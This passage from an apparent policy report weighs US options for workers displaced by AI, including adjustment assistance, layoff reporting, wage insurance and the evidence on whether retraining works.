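None of these programmes is specifically for workers displaced by AI. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" scheme that could expand if job losses increased. The obvious model is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has the longest history of any US programme of this kind, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

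A programme like that has to decide which layoffs AI caused. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance already applied its rules unevenly, and AI's role in a layoff would be harder to judge than that of a factory moving abroad. A firm may cut jobs because of software, weak sales and a merger at once. Companies attributed only about 1% of recent displacements to AI, so a programme that relied on employers' own explanations would help very few people.

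Better reporting might help a little. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass-layoff notices whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI layoffs to the Labor Department. These measures would improve the statistics, but an employer that fears bad publicity can still give another reason for its layoffs.

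It would be simpler to qualify workers by occupation, as Goldman did in its study, or to help all displaced workers whatever the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* supports the second approach, calling for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted policies that can adapt, because it predicts that AI's effects will be uneven. A programme could combine the two by giving all displaced workers the same basic benefits and offering longer courses to those from shrinking occupations.

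According to *Economic Stabilizers*, an issue of The Job, a newsletter about work and training, Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals. The proposals include a bill to collect better data on AI and jobs and another to encourage AI skills through tax credits. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic describes AI as a possible "general substitute for human labor". For its milder scenario, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and reform of occupational licences, which can force people to repeat training when they move. Both AI companies benefit if the public believes that job losses will be manageable, so their support is not independent evidence that these policies would be enough.

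### The argument over retraining

Advocates of retraining point first to how much displaced workers lose. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that a displaced worker with long tenure typically loses about $220,000 by retirement, and more if they have to enter a new industry or occupation. A course that recovers only a tenth of that loss is worth $22,000. Advocates also expect there to be jobs to train for. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* argues that AI will create many new jobs as well as destroy old ones, and that workers will have to keep adapting as it improves.

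There is also a political argument for government help. The Hamilton Project points out that workers who bear such losses without insurance have good reason to oppose the changes that cause them, even when most people benefit. Equitable Growth cites research linking governments' failure to respond to economic disruption with the rise of right-wing populism. But this is an argument for help that works, since workers who give up a year's pay for a useless certificate may end up angrier than if the government had offered nothing.

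Jacobs doubts that public retraining will do much for people who lose jobs to AI. He thinks there may be too few good jobs to train for, at least for some years. He also thinks many people can't or won't retrain, especially those near retirement or with serious health or family problems. If AI takes over core mental skills quickly, he argues, workers and colleges will struggle to know what to learn or teach.

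These are good reasons for caution, but Jacobs reads the US record somewhat too pessimistically. He relies on the national trial, which could hardly have detected a moderate benefit, and on the matched evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, from which he reports only the comparison less favourable to training. He doesn't mention Hyman's natural experiment, which found large gains for several years. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Miami Herald, goes further and calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". That is hard to reconcile with the 207 studies that Card and colleagues reviewed, in which, after the first year, training raised employment considerably more than job-search help did.

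Jacobs's most useful proposal is to run randomized experiments on workers displaced by technology, and such a trial need not cost much. If a lottery assigned course places, and 80% of winners and 20% of losers retrained, about 510 people in each group would be enough to detect a benefit as large as the one Goldman found. At $3,500 each, courses for the winners would cost under $2 million. Such a large gap in take-up would be hard to achieve, so the trial would need popular courses with more applicants than places and no close substitute nearby. Researchers could follow both groups cheaply through payroll records, with occasional surveys to find out who was unemployed.

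The Economic Policy Institute thinks the debate about AI distracts from the more important problem of employers having too much power over pay. It points to the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing quickly, yet most workers' wages rose because unemployment was low. In May 2026, it argued that the best AI policy for workers would be better social insurance, fewer obstacles to forming unions and lower unemployment (Economic Policy Institute, 2026).

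Goldman's results give this view some support. A recession widened the gap in repeated unemployment between technology-displaced and other displaced workers by about 5 points, half the size of the difference associated with retraining. Avoiding a recession would prevent that harm without retraining anyone. But while low unemployment helps a typesetter find another job, it doesn't restore demand for typesetting. Technology-displaced workers did worse than other displaced workers over the whole forty years, which included the boom of the late 1990s.

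Some proposals combine these positions. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining, partly so that more workers come into contact with a union. Unions may know which local employers are hiring and which courses those employers respect. But union membership is at a historic low, so unions would have to open offices and hire staff in many places where they have few members. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan, who helped write one of the first proposals for wage insurance in 1986, estimates the cost of "transition insurance" for workers affected by AI.

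Governments also have to decide how much to do before they know how many jobs AI will eliminate. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a plan from November 2026, argues that this uncertainty should not stop them from passing policies that can help workers now. The argument is especially strong for wage insurance and unemployment benefits, which cost little if the layoffs never come. Training requires spending in advance, because colleges need teachers, equipment and contacts with employers before the first student arrives. Several of the sectoral programmes that did best in trials had been running for years, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before funding courses will mostly pay for new and untested ones.
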